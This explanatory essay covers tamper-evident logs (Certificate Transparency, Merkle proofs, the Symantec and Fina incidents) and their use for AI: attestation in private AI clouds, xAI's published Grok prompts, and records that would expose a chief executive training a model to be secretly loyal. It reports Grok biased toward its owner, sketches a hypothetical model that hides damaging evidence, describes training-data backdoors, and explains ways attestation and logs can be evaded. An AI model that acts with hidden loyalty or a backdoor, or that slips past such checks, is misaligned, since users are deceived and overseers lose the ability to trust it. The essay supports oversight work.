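1. The authority drafts the certificate it intends to issue, signs the draft and submits it to several logs run by other organisations. A wrongly issued draft counts against the authority as much as a finished certificate would, even if it never issues one.
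2. Each log's operator checks that the draft traces back to an authority the log accepts, and stores the signatures that show who was responsible. The operator returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate to the log within a fixed period called the maximum merge delay.
3. The authority puts the timestamps into the finished certificate.
4. A visitor's browser checks the signatures on the timestamps. Many modern browsers reject a certificate without proof of logging from at least two logs, according to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025).
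5. The operator adds the certificate to the log and signs a hash that covers the whole log.
6. Programs called monitors download every new entry and look for particular names. A bank's monitor, for instance, would look for certificates in the bank's name that the bank did not request.

The fourth step addresses a gap in hash chains, which can't reveal actions that were never logged. At the US labor board, someone with a powerful enough account could have worked with logging switched off. A certificate authority can likewise keep a false certificate out of the logs, but a browser that requires timestamps from the logs will then reject it. The authority therefore has to give outsiders the evidence before it can deceive that browser's users.

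The browser sees only a promise to log the certificate, which leaves a short window for misuse. According to Laurie and colleagues, someone could use a false certificate for at most twice the maximum merge delay before monitors can see it. With a delay of 24 hours, that would be two days.

The logs can be public because websites already show their certificates to every visitor. Secrecy, which made it hard to find a safe holder for President Yoon's call records, is a much smaller problem here, although a certificate can reveal the name of a server that its owner would rather keep private. A log operator cannot tell a false certificate from a genuine one, because usually only the owner of the domain name knows whether they asked for it. The system therefore depends on owners to check the logs.

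### A Merkle tree with eight entries

Checking an early entry in a hash chain against the latest hash means recalculating everything in between. Certificate logs avoid this with a Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, which combines hashes in pairs. It is essentially the tree that Crosby and Wallach proposed for tamper-evident logs. Here is one for a log with eight certificates:

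```
                        root
                /                  \
           h1234                    h5678
          /     \                  /     \
       h12       h34            h56       h78
      /   \     /   \          /   \     /   \
     h1   h2   h3   h4        h5   h6   h7   h8
```

The bottom row holds the hash of each certificate's entry. Each hash above that row is the hash of the two hashes directly below it, so h12 is the hash of h1 and h2 together. The operator signs the root along with the number of entries. Changing any certificate would change every hash on the path above it, including the root.

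An inclusion proof shows that a certificate is in the log. Suppose an auditor has the sixth certificate and the signed root. The auditor calculates h6 from the certificate, and the operator supplies three other hashes:

| The auditor has | The operator supplies | Together they give |
|---|---|---|
| h6 | h5 | h56 |
| h56 | h78 | h5678 |
| h5678 | h1234 | the root |

If the result matches the signed root, the certificate is in the log. An operator who left it out would have no practical way to find false hashes that produce the signed root.

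Doubling the number of entries adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. A proof for a log with eight certificates (2³) needs three hashes, and one for a log with a billion (slightly less than 2³⁰) needs about 30. At 32 bytes each, 30 hashes take up 960 bytes.

A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries since the last check. Suppose a monitor kept the signed root from when the log had six entries. That root was the hash of h1234 and h56. The log now has eight entries, and the operator supplies h1234, h56 and h78. The monitor combines h1234 with h56 and gets the old root. It then combines h56 with h78 to get h5678, and h1234 with h5678 to get the new root. Both calculations use the same h1234 and h56, so the first six entries have not changed. If the operator had altered the third certificate, h1234 would be different and no set of hashes could produce both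 roots. For a billion entries, this proof needs at most 31 hashes.

### Two histories from one log

A dishonest operator could keep two trees and show them to different people, which is called a split view. Suppose the sixth entry is a false certificate for a bank in one tree and a harmless certificate for a flower shop in the other. The operator shows the first tree to the customer under attack and the second to the bank's monitor. The customer's browser could ask for an inclusion proof and get a valid one, and the monitor would find nothing wrong. Each tree is consistent with itself, so each passes every test described so far.

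If the customer's software and the bank's monitor ever compare the roots they received, they can catch the operator, because two different roots for the same number of entries, both signed by the operator, prove that it cheated. The operator also cannot merge the trees later, because no consistency proof connects them. To avoid detection, it must keep showing the first tree to everyone who has seen it, for as long as they check the log, and those people must never compare roots with anyone who has seen the second.

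Comparing roots in this way is called gossip. Laurie and colleagues left it undefined as a subject of active research, and accepted that users must therefore treat each log as a trusted third party. *Google plans to distrust all current Symantec certificates* (Böck, 2017) reported that the researcher Andrew Ayer had set up a gossip tool to detect inconsistencies between what the logs show different people.

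Requiring timestamps from two logs also helps, because an authority would then need two dishonest log operators to hide a certificate. Browsers could insist on inclusion proofs too, but fetching one from a log reveals to the log's operator which site the user is visiting.

### How Symantec lost its certificate business

On 14 September 2015 Thawte, a certificate authority run by the security company Symantec, signed a draft certificate for google.com that Google had not requested. Since January, Chrome had required extended validation certificates, such as this one, to be logged. Google found the certificate in the public logs, and *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015) announced the discovery on 18 September. The certificate came from an internal test at Symantec and was valid for one day, and Google had no reason to think that users were at risk.

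Symantec investigated and admitted that it had issued 23 test certificates without the domain owners' knowledge. According to *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015), Google then found several more with "a few minutes of work", using only the public logs, which were incomplete. Symantec looked again and found another 164, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered. The test certificates went back to April 2009, according to *CA/Symantec Issues*, a record kept by the browser maker Mozilla. Google then required Symantec to log every certificate it issued from 1 June 2016.

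After this warning, on 19 January 2017, Ayer published about 270 suspicious certificates from the logs, issued by several authorities including Symantec, according to Symantec's later account. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) reports that the investigation that followed showed Symantec had let other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight and had known about their security problems for some time. Fordham University's *Google slaps Symantec for sloppy certs, slow show of SNAFUs* (2017) quotes Google as saying that the number of certificates in question had grown from 127 to at least 30,000. CircleID's *Google to distrust Symantec issued certificates amid misuse* (2017) reported that Symantec strongly objected to Google's response.

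Google first proposed that Chrome accept Symantec's certificates for shorter and shorter periods. After months of public debate, it set a timetable for withdrawing trust altogether. In April 2018 Chrome began rejecting certificates that Symantec had issued before 1 June 2016, when it first had to log every certificate, so those least likely to have a public record lost trust first. In October 2018 Chrome began rejecting nearly all the rest. Several browser makers agreed on the plan, and Firefox followed a similar schedule.

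According to Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI*, early versions of Chrome 70 showed a full-page warning when users opened a site that still had one of these certificates. Few businesses can tolerate such a warning, so customers had to replace their certificates whatever they thought of the dispute. Symantec could have rebuilt its systems and regained trust, but it sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, instead.

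Browser makers began the last stage 21 months after Ayer's post, whereas most had dropped DigiNotar within a week of the Gmail user's complaint. One reason for the delay is that rejecting all of Symantec's certificates at once would have cut off many websites whose owners had done nothing wrong. An authority with many customers can therefore expect slower punishment than a small one.

The Symantec case is better evidence that browser makers can punish an authority than that the threat of punishment deters misconduct. Outsiders had already used the logs to correct Symantec's account in 2015, yet its supervision of other organisations remained poor. Much of what Symantec did also looks like carelessness, whereas the deterrence condition assumes an insider who weighs up an act before committing it. A company can still respond to the threat by spending more on supervision, and Symantec's punishment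 gave other authorities good reason to do so.

### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Millions of devices send the names of websites to Cloudflare's free service at the internet address 1.1.1.1 and get back the numerical addresses they need to connect. Some of these devices encrypt their requests and check a certificate for 1.1.1.1. An attacker who had a false certificate and could intercept the traffic might see which sites people looked up, or send them to the wrong ones.

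Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. All twelve went into the public logs. The first certificate is dated 18 February 2024. The first public report that Cloudflare lists came 561 days later, in a post on the technology forum Hacker News on 1 September 2025.

Fina said it had been testing its systems and someone had entered the wrong addresses. This is plausible, because the certificates named a fictional company called TEST D.D. and, as iTnews' *Cert authority issued multiple rogue TLS credentials for Cloudflare DNS* noted, engineers often misuse 1.1.1.1 in tests. But Fina had revoked nine of the twelve certificates before the public report, one of them within a minute, and kept issuing more. Its staff were evidently dealing with these certificates, though they may not have noticed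 the address.

Cloudflare was better placed than almost anyone to find them, since it operates some of the logs and runs a monitor that alerts its customers to suspicious certificates. Its engineers wrote, "We failed three times." The monitor did not send alerts about certificates for IP addresses. It also lacked an adequate filter, and Cloudflare has too many names and certificates for its staff to review them all by hand. Because the alerts were so noisy, Cloudflare had not turned them on for all its domains.

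A company usually knows which authorities it buys certificates from, and the genuine certificate for 1.1.1.1 came from DigiCert. A simple filter that flagged certificates from any authority the company didn't use would have caught all twelve, provided the monitor covered IP addresses and Cloudflare did no other business with Fina.

The first two people to report the problem directly to Cloudflare did not get through either. They used its official channel for security reports on 2 and 3 September, and staff misjudged both reports. A message to a public mailing list finally reached the right team later on 3 September. After that, things moved quickly:

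| Time on 3–4 September 2025 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 September, 10:59 | Cloudflare's team picks up the message on the mailing list |
| 12:08 | Cloudflare declares an incident |
| 12:16 | Cloudflare notifies Fina, Microsoft and an EU trust service provider |
| 21:27 | Microsoft tells Cloudflare that it is blocking the certificates |
| 4 September, 06:13 to 06:33 | Fina revokes the last three |

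Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. Fina said that the secret keys had never left a controlled environment and that it had destroyed them, but Cloudflare could not verify this. The danger was also limited because Apple, Android, Mozilla and Chrome did not trust Fina by default, although Microsoft and the EU provider did. Cloudflare promised better alerts and a better process for handling reports, and later that month it added a public dashboard of certificate activity.

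In the deterrence condition, p was close to 1 from the first day because the certificates were in logs that Fina could not edit. However, r was close to zero for 18 months. Anyone could have downloaded the evidence, but it was unlikely to reach someone who understood it and could respond. Public evidence can even be easier to neglect than a private tip, since everyone may assume someone else is reading it. In 2015, Google had caught Symantec's test certificate within four days because Google's staff were looking for certificates in the company's name.

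The discovery also depended on Fina having logged the certificates. Most programs that look up addresses, unlike browsers, do not require proof of logging, so the certificates would have worked just as well against those programs without being logged. Cloudflare called the detection lucky. A careless authority may log its mistakes routinely, but one that meant to spy on people's lookups would have had no reason to log the certificates.

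### What the logs need from readers and browser makers

Certificate Transparency needs a log that the certificate authority does not control, someone who reads it, and a browser maker willing to punish the authority for violations the reader finds. DigiNotar's only logs were on servers that the intruder controlled. Fina's certificates were recorded in outside logs, but nobody was reading them attentively. If browser makers did not enforce the rules, an authority could ignore both the logs and their readers, as it can for programs that don't check for proof of logging.

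This gives browser makers great power. Google was the victim of Symantec's test certificate in 2015, ran one of the logs that recorded it, investigated the case and decided the penalty. No court had to approve, and Symantec objected but still lost its business. Cloudflare has since reported that Chrome and Mozilla would also stop trusting certificates that another authority, Entrust, issued after November 2024, over concerns about its compliance with security standards.

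Public evidence partly limits this power. Google shared its 2015 findings with the other companies that maintain root stores so they could check them, and it changed its 2017 proposal after an open debate. If Google had invented the charges, Mozilla could have compared them with the logs and declined to join in. But a browser maker is also an insider for its own browser. It chooses which authorities and logs the browser trusts, and it could release a version that accepts unlogged certificates, a change that the certificate logs would not record.

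## AI services that must publish the software they run

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Before a device sends any data, it checks that the server is running software that Apple has entered in a public log, much as many browsers reject certificates that an authority has kept out of public logs. The insiders, Apple's own engineers and executives, could still write software that spies on users, but devices will not send it any data until Apple has logged it publicly.

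Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024. Meta adopted a similar publication rule for Private Processing, which runs AI features in WhatsApp. Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025 and relied more on an outside auditor. These designs do a good deal to stop a company from reading its users' data, but they offer much less assurance that the AI model's answers are honest.

### Servers without an administrator's login

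An end-to-end encrypted messaging service can pass along text without being able to read it. An AI service must decrypt the text for its model to process, and whoever controls an ordinary server can then copy it. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* gives examples of how data could be exposed without bad intent. A new version of the service might start logging sensitive data, or an administrator might copy some while backing up a server during an outage. Outsiders would not find out, because they usually have no way to check which software a cloud company is running.

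Apple therefore left out the tools that administrators normally use. The servers have no debugging tools and no remote shell, the command line through which staff control a distant machine. They also lack general-purpose logging, so the only log entries and performance figures that can leave a server are of kinds Apple specified in advance. Staff cannot add these tools later, because the hardware runs only code that Apple has signed and approved for that server, and nobody can add to the approved code while the server is running.

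Berulis described accounts at the US labor board whose holders could restrict or delete the system's logs. Apple's design has no such account, even for Apple. The server also deletes a user's data after answering, and it discards the key to its storage each time it restarts, so anything left there becomes unreadable.

### How a phone decides whether to send a request

Suppose a woman asks her iPhone to summarise a long letter from her doctor, and the task needs one of Apple's larger models. The phone requests a few available servers from Apple's load balancer, which spreads work across the servers. The phone sends a single-use credential that shows the request is valid without identifying her, and a relay run by another company hides her internet address.

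Each server has an attestation, a statement signed by its hardware that identifies the software the server is running. The attestation contains hashes of that software, called measurements. It also certifies an encryption key whose secret half never leaves a security processor in the server's chip.

The phone checks that Apple has certified each server's hardware and that the measurements match a release in the public log. It then encrypts the letter so that only the servers that passed can read it. If none pass, the phone sends nothing.

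Suppose the log lists the current release as 7be2 (the hashes here are invented). An engineer changes one line of the software so that it saves a copy of every letter, and the hash becomes c90d. The phone doesn't find c90d in the log, so it doesn't send the letter. The engineer can't pass off the altered software as 7be2, because the hardware computes the hash.

The hidden identities and the relay also serve what Apple calls non-targetability, which means that an attacker who has compromised a few servers should not be able to steer a chosen person's requests to them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each request goes to one of 1,000 servers at random and the attacker controls ten. The attacker sees about 1% of all requests. The chance of seeing at least one of a particular person's next 50 requests is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%, but the requests arrive without a name, so the attacker may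 not know which are that person's. To be sure of seeing them all, the attacker would need nearly every server, and an attack that large is more likely to be noticed.

### An altered release in the public log

The phone checks only that a release is in the log, so an insider with the authority to sign and log software can enter an altered release, and phones will accept it. The design therefore prevents him from secretly running altered software on users' data. If he is willing to publish the alteration, the design doesn't stop him, but it leaves a log entry that nobody can later remove undetected.

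At first the log entry reveals very little, because no one can tell from a hash what the software does. Apple promises to publish the software within 90 days of the log entry, or sooner if relevant updates become available. If c90d entered the log on 1 March, phones could send it letters that day, but researchers might have to wait until 30 May to examine it. Web certificate logs usually have to publish a certificate within 24 hours of receiving it.

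The hash still limits what Apple can do in the meantime. If Apple published an innocent version on 30 May, its hash would not match the entry from 1 March. If Apple published nothing, researchers would see an entry with no matching software.

How much the delay matters depends on what the insider wants. An executive who expects to be running the company next year has reason to fear what researchers will find in June. Someone who needs a month of private letters to win an election or blackmail a rival may have finished before researchers can start. In the deterrence condition, p is close to 1, but a requires people to act in time, which they can't do until they have seen the software.

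### What outside researchers can inspect

Cloudflare overlooked twelve false certificates for 18 months because nobody was reading the public logs closely enough. Apple pays people to look for flaws in its Private Cloud Compute system, and *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* lists rewards of up to $1 million for an attack that lets an outsider run code of their choice with full permissions, up to $250,000 for remote access to a user's request, and up to $100,000 for getting a server to run code that its attestation does not cover.

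Researchers can download each release and confirm that it matches the log. They can also run it in a virtual machine on an ordinary Mac, change it and observe the effects. Apple made only small modifications to the server software so that it could run this way. Apple has also published the source code of some important parts, including the program on the user's device that enforces the log check and the one on the server that filters outgoing logs.

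Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reported that a researcher at the security firm used the virtual machine to find a flaw that compromised the privacy guarantees of Apple's Private Cloud Compute, and that Apple paid him $150,000. The Space Lab's *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Let a Researcher Write Files as Root* (2026) reported that Apple had fixed the flaw and that the published research described no attack on the live service. It also reported that tampered and clean test servers looked the same in the parts of the attestation the researcher could inspect.

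That last result is the most worrying for this design. An attestation covers only what the hardware measures. If unmeasured data can change how a server behaves, the phone may approve a tampered server, and the log will contain nothing unusual. The recorder that Bindschaedler and colleagues built for AI agents has a similar limit.

### WhatsApp's audit and Google's

Meta announced Private Processing in April 2025 for tasks such as summarising unread messages. It runs on AMD and NVIDIA processors that keep a program's data encrypted or isolated from the rest of the machine and from Meta's administrators. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a technical guide updated in October 2026, requires that any attempt to weaken the protection either stop data from reaching the server or become publicly discoverable. Cloudflare, rather than Meta, currently holds the log that phones check.

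The security firm Trail of Bits audited the system before launch and found 28 problems, eight of them serious. Its *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes several that defeated attestation. In one case, the servers read some configuration settings after the hardware had taken its measurements. A malicious insider at Meta could have used those settings to load spying software, and phones would still have approved the server.

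The attestation also contained nothing to show when the server had made it. An attacker who broke into a server once could have copied its attestation and keys, set up a fake server elsewhere and deceived phones indefinitely. Meta now includes a random number from the phone in each attestation, which ties the attestation to a single connection. Meta also restricted the configuration settings.

Meta fixed 16 of the problems completely before launch and four partly. It left eight minor ones unfixed and explained why. The audit is good evidence that an outside review can improve such a system, and that a company can design one around the right principles and still leave openings that its own staff could exploit. Trail of Bits concluded that the approach can work but expects other companies to make similar mistakes.

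Having Cloudflare hold the log makes it harder for Meta to rewrite, but the system still requires trust. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* notes in its list of findings that the system relies on "a centralized honest party". As with certificate logs, a dishonest operator could in principle show one history to a targeted phone and another to researchers.

Google's service supports features on its Pixel phones, such as summaries of recordings. In its technical brief, Google based the first release's claim to outside verification on an auditor's approval of the design, and said that it planned further transparency and attestation to let outsiders check more. According to The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025), the security company NCC Group did the audit between April and September 2025 and found three problems with attestation. NCC Group also found that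 someone could sometimes identify users from the timing of traffic through the relay that hides their addresses. Google considered that risk low because so many people use the system simultaneously.

NCC Group (2025) included a transparency log in its review but noted that its coverage of some components, including the log, was limited. An audit also describes the system only as it was at the time. If Google changed the software in October, a September audit would not cover the change, whereas a phone that checks a public log does so for each connection.

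### What stays in the company's hands

Apple makes the server chips and certifies their keys. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) pointed out that Apple therefore effectively owns the attestation keys, which limits what attestation can guarantee to users. An insider who got Apple to certify a key he held on an ordinary computer could use it to sign any attestation, including one for the honest release 7be2. Phones would send him data, and the log would show nothing wrong.

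Apple addresses the insider threat by involving more people. Several teams check each server against independent records before Apple certifies it, and an observer from outside the company monitors the process. An outside auditor also examines Apple's controls over preparing and checking the servers, and Apple publishes the reports every quarter. An insider would have to deceive or recruit several people, which is harder than giving one engineer an order, but these checks all take place within a process that Apple runs.

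In June 2026 Apple announced that it would also run the service on Google's cloud, using hardware from Google, Intel and NVIDIA, with additional safeguards for those servers. For components that someone could use to extract data, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* promises attestation based on keys from at least two independent suppliers, so corrupting one supplier would not be enough to forge it. The paper also describes an append-only ledger of every Google machine in the service. MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) reported that the full protections were not in place at the announcement and that Apple planned to add them during testing.

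WhatsApp already partly divides control this way, because AMD and NVIDIA, not Meta, hold the hardware keys. Sophisticated attackers with physical access to a server can sometimes defeat its hardware protections, no matter who made the hardware.

The phone's software is another weak point. Apple writes the code that checks the log, and an update could remove the check. If Apple sent that update to every iPhone, a researcher could compare it with the previous version. Outsiders would be much less likely to notice if Apple could send it to just one person's phone. Meta has the same power over WhatsApp, because it writes the code that determines which servers the app trusts. Each company therefore both runs the service and controls the software that checks it, whereas with web certificates, the authority that might cheat and the browser maker that enforces the rules are usually different companies.

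The company also decides how much of its software people can easily read. Apple publishes every release in binary form, the machine instructions that the server runs. Experts can analyse binaries, but they work much faster from source code, the version that programmers write. Apple publishes only some of its source code, and even then a researcher needs to know that the published source produced the binary. A reproducible build lets anyone check this by turning the same source into an identical binary, with the same hash.

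*Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, noted that neither Apple nor Meta had fully reproducible builds for these services and that Google had published no source code. Trail of Bits rated the lack of reproducibility at WhatsApp as a serious problem, and wrote in April 2026 that Meta had made progress but that full reproducibility was still difficult. Without reproducible builds, an insider could publish harmless source code alongside a binary that does something else, and researchers would have to find the difference in the machine code.

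### What a published hash reveals about a model

Suppose the keys are safe, the phone makes its checks, and researchers have read all the software. The company's chief executive could still have had the model trained to favour him. The model would answer normally almost all the time, but when someone asked for help investigating him, it would leave out the most damaging evidence. Forethought is concerned about AI systems loyal to one person, and someone could create such a system without altering the software around the model.

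Meta's log covers model weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model responds. The log could show that the biased model's file had not changed since Meta published its hash. Every phone would correctly report a match, because the hash identifies the file but doesn't show whether the model was trained honestly.

Having the model's weights would help researchers look for a hidden loyalty to the chief executive, but not enough. People can read source code and see an instruction to copy letters, but weights are billions of unlabeled numbers, so researchers would have to question the model and look for odd answers. If the loyalty affects one request in a billion, a million randomly chosen test questions have about one chance in a thousand of triggering it. Nuclear inspectors can calculate how many cans to sample because they know how many are in the store, but nobody can list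 every question a user might ask.

Apple's virtual machine lets researchers run demonstration models, which may not behave like the ones that serve the public. Outside audits of Apple's servers do not resolve this problem, because Apple says the auditor gives no opinion or assurance about its AI services.

Logging the model restricts a dishonest company in some ways. If phones accept only logged weights and nobody can steer a particular user to a particular server, the company cannot easily keep a loyal model for journalists and an honest one for everyone else. It would have to give the loyal model to a large share of users and rely on it to detect from the request itself when to act, so far more people might notice something strange. The log also records when each change was made. If users saw the answers shift in the first week of March, investigators could check whether the company had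 replaced the model that week.

The hash could also help prove a case later. If a former employee leaked a set of weights and said that the public had been using them, anyone could compute their hash and compare it with the log. But if the company had deleted every copy, investigators could not recover the original model from the hash to test it, although they could still use the hash to reject a substitute.

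Privacy makes investigation harder. Apple designed its servers to keep no trace of requests or answers. This protects users from Apple's staff, but it also leaves no central record of what the model told people. If the model misled a thousand investigators, only they would have its answers, and each might take an omission for an ordinary mistake. A company could keep a central record for a model that works for a government or inside the company, where those in charge have a weaker claim to privacy than someone asking about a doctor's letter. Finding out whether someone had deliberately trained a loyalty into the model would also require records of the training data and of who ordered each change, which a log of finished files doesn't contain.

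## AI developers whose leaders control the safeguards

A company can change what its chatbot tells people without retraining the model by editing the system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before each conversation. Twice in 2025, users noticed edits to the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and both times xAI disowned the edits. After the second time, xAI began publishing its prompts.

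The published prompts helped outsiders show how xAI was steering Grok. But outsiders could not confirm which instructions Grok was running, and publication did not restrain Musk when he said he wanted a change.

### Two edits that xAI disowned

In February 2025, users found that someone had told Grok, xAI's chatbot, to ignore all sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Grok had been naming both men when people asked who spread the most misinformation on X, Musk's social network. Fortune (2025) reported that Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, blamed an employee who thought the change would help and made it without asking anyone to confirm it. He said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. xAI reversed the change after users pointed it out. According to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation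 claims* (2025), the company's reviewers had reportedly missed the change.

Babuschkin said that xAI deliberately let users read the prompt. The prompt told Grok never to display it, and he said this was to keep it from appearing in answers by accident. In April The Decoder found that Grok no longer named either man, however the question was phrased. The Decoder cited no instruction this time, but took the consistency of the answers as a sign that xAI had changed them intentionally.

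At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone edited the prompt for Grok's replies on X. People who asked about unrelated subjects, such as business software, got comments about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement printed by VentureBeat, xAI called the edit unauthorised and said someone had circumvented the review process for prompt changes. The company promised to publish its prompts on GitHub and let the public comment on every change. It also promised extra checks on employees and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It did not name the person responsible or explain how they had avoided review.

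In both accounts, a subordinate got around a control. Better review can fix that, but it does much less to constrain a chief executive, because the reviewers work for him. If Musk had ordered either edit and the reviewers had approved it, the edit would have been authorised. Neither account contains evidence that he ordered either one.

### What published prompts can prove

Even a partial record was more than most of xAI's competitors offered. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found in July that OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed no system prompts for their leading systems, and that Meta and DeepSeek disclosed none for the services they hosted themselves.

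The published history let New York Times reporters recreate earlier versions of Grok by applying xAI's old prompts through its developer interface. They asked each version 41 political questions written by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers to the political right* reports that by 11 July the updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions. Grok declined to say whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016 when given the 16 May prompt, but named the left when given a July prompt that asked for "politically incorrect" answers. A business version without these instructions gave much more neutral answers.

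That experiment showed how the published text affected the model, but not whether xAI was running only that text. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the 4 July weekend xAI added a public instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Grok then posted praise of Hitler. The new instruction seemed the obvious cause, but Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI blamed a 7 July update to code outside the model, which restored a set of discarded instructions for 16 hours.

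One of those instructions told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this text never appeared in the published history. If xAI's explanation is right, Grok ran for 16 hours on instructions that the public record did not contain, and nothing in the record revealed the gap. The omission may have been an accident, since xAI's staff updated the record by hand. Willison recommended that xAI publish each prompt automatically when it went live. That would prevent accidental omissions, but whoever controls the publishing program could still make it publish a different text. Preventing that would require something like the attestations that iPhones check before they send data to Apple's servers.

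Without attestation, outsiders can only compare behaviour. They could give the published prompt to the developers' version of Grok, ask that version and the live one the same question 100 times each, and count the answers. If the developers' version named Musk 60 times and the live one five times, chance could not explain the difference, but an innocent cause could, such as a newer model or different search results. The testers would also have to think of the right question.

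Some favouritism may not come from the prompt. In July 2025 the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering controversial questions. xAI explained that when users asked Grok for its opinion, the model reasoned that it had none and looked for the company's or Musk's. Willison's *13 posts tagged “xai”* (2026) reports that xAI then added a line to the prompt telling Grok not to base its answers on Musk's stated beliefs. That November, Grok called Musk fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and smarter than Einstein. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* reports that Musk blamed users for manipulating Grok, and that xAI appeared to be deleting the posts. Manipulation, training and an unpublished instruction could all have produced the same praise, so nobody could identify the cause from the published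 prompts alone.

A company that releases its code also chooses where the public record of changes begins. In July 2026 users discovered that xAI's programming tool, Grok Build, could upload everything in the folder where they ran it. One user reported that it had uploaded his password database. xAI disabled the feature, promised to delete the data and released the tool's code. Willison noted that the release's change history contained a single entry, so nobody outside could see how the code had developed. Deleting the data protects users but also removes the best evidence of what xAI collected.

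Musk made some of his changes openly. When a user asked Grok for the greatest threat to Western civilisation, its answer was misinformation and disinformation. Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer became low fertility rates, one of his concerns, as WBUR (2025) reported. The February and May edits embarrassed xAI, so exposure was enough to make the company reverse them. Exposure had less effect on changes that Musk wanted. xAI withdrew the instruction about political incorrectness after the Hitler posts, but by 15 July it had restored a prompt that allowed such answers.

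### AI that serves a company's leaders

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, who wrote the Forethought study of AI-enabled coups, describe three risks from systems far more capable than Grok.

The first risk is a workforce of AI systems that openly obey an institution's head. In one scenario, a company builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers. Some staff want ethical limits, but managers argue that these would reduce productivity, and the finished system obeys any lawful instruction. The second risk is secret loyalty. A chief executive could have an obedient system make the next model secretly loyal to him, and that model could pass the loyalty on to its successors, one of which an army might eventually buy. The third risk is exclusive access, where a few people use AI much more capable than anyone else's for strategy, hacking or weapons research.

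Tamper evidence is most useful against secret loyalty, which depends on concealment. It adds less against an openly obedient workforce, which is visible from the start. Exclusive access leaves usage logs, provided the people with access cannot exempt themselves from logging. But Forethought notes that inserting a secret loyalty may not be illegal, so even a perfect record might show only that the chief executive did something lawful.

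*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on the same danger from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, defines integrity as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications". A chief executive's order is authorised, so a change made on that order violates integrity only if it is secret. Banerjee and Aarne rank ideological bias as the least worrying result of tampering, since ordinary tests find it fairly easily. Grok supports their point about detection, but finding a bias doesn't remove it if the owner wants it there.

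More dangerous changes are harder to find. Banerjee and Aarne cite research by the AI company Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to give models of several sizes a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase sets off. An auditor who read a million documents chosen at random from a training set of a billion would have about a 22% chance of seeing any of the 250, and might not recognise it. Keeping a record of who added each batch of data is therefore more promising than reading the data.

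### Which proposals prevent and which record

Other proposals concern what companies do with models before the public sees them. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes an audit team that reports to the board of directors. The team would examine the models, surrounding systems such as access controls and logs, and governance, including who can override a safeguard. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) proposes two bodies to oversee a company's own use of its models, with different levels of access for different staff.

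*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) sets out what companies should tell regulators about their internal use of AI models. For the risk from insiders, it covers means (how much harm the model could help someone do), motive (how the company vets its staff) and opportunity (how many people have each level of access).

| Proposal | Measures that mainly prevent | Measures that mainly create evidence |
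|---|---|---|
| Forethought | AI that refuses to insert loyalties; separate teams for each stage of development; joint approval for access to unguarded models | Logs of internal use; audits for secret loyalties; hashes of models kept in several places; AI that alerts outsiders |
| Banerjee and Aarne | Access controls; filters on training data; blocking harmful actions in use | Tamper-proof logs; records of where data came from; tests of finished models |
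| Gomez and colleagues | None directly | Audit findings for the board |
| Stix and colleagues | Levels of access; oversight of decisions to use a model internally | Reports to selected staff and government agencies |
| Delaney and colleagues | None directly | Regular risk reports; a confidential section on insiders |

A chief executive could undo most of the preventive measures, for instance by merging teams that were kept separate or retraining an AI that refuses his orders. If he ordered that the AI be trained to be loyal to him, a hash taken after training would not reveal this, so the record has to cover the training itself.

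### A chief executive orders a change in training

In the earlier example, the chief executive wants the company's model to leave out damaging evidence about him, so he tells the head of training to add 400 example conversations that teach it to do so. The following design combines several of these proposals and would make that order hard to hide.

The company's computers start a training job only after staff file a change record. The record names the person who asked for the change, the engineer making it and a reviewer from another team. It also gives the reason for the change and contains hashes of the starting model, the data and the code. When the job ends, the system adds the hash of the finished model. Nobody can later replace the 400 conversations with harmless ones undetected.

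Every hour the system sends the latest hash and the number of records to an outside audit firm and a regulator. The audit firm also receives an encrypted copy of each record and, for small jobs like this one, an encrypted copy of the data. The chair of the board's audit committee, the audit firm and the regulator each hold one part of the key, and any two parts can decrypt the copies. If the chief executive wins over one of the three, that key holder cannot decrypt the copies alone or stop the other two from doing so.

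Four events set off an alarm at the audit firm:

- An hourly message is late, or the count of records falls.
- The company is running a model that matches no training record.
- Someone uses an emergency exemption, or replaces a reviewer who has refused to sign.
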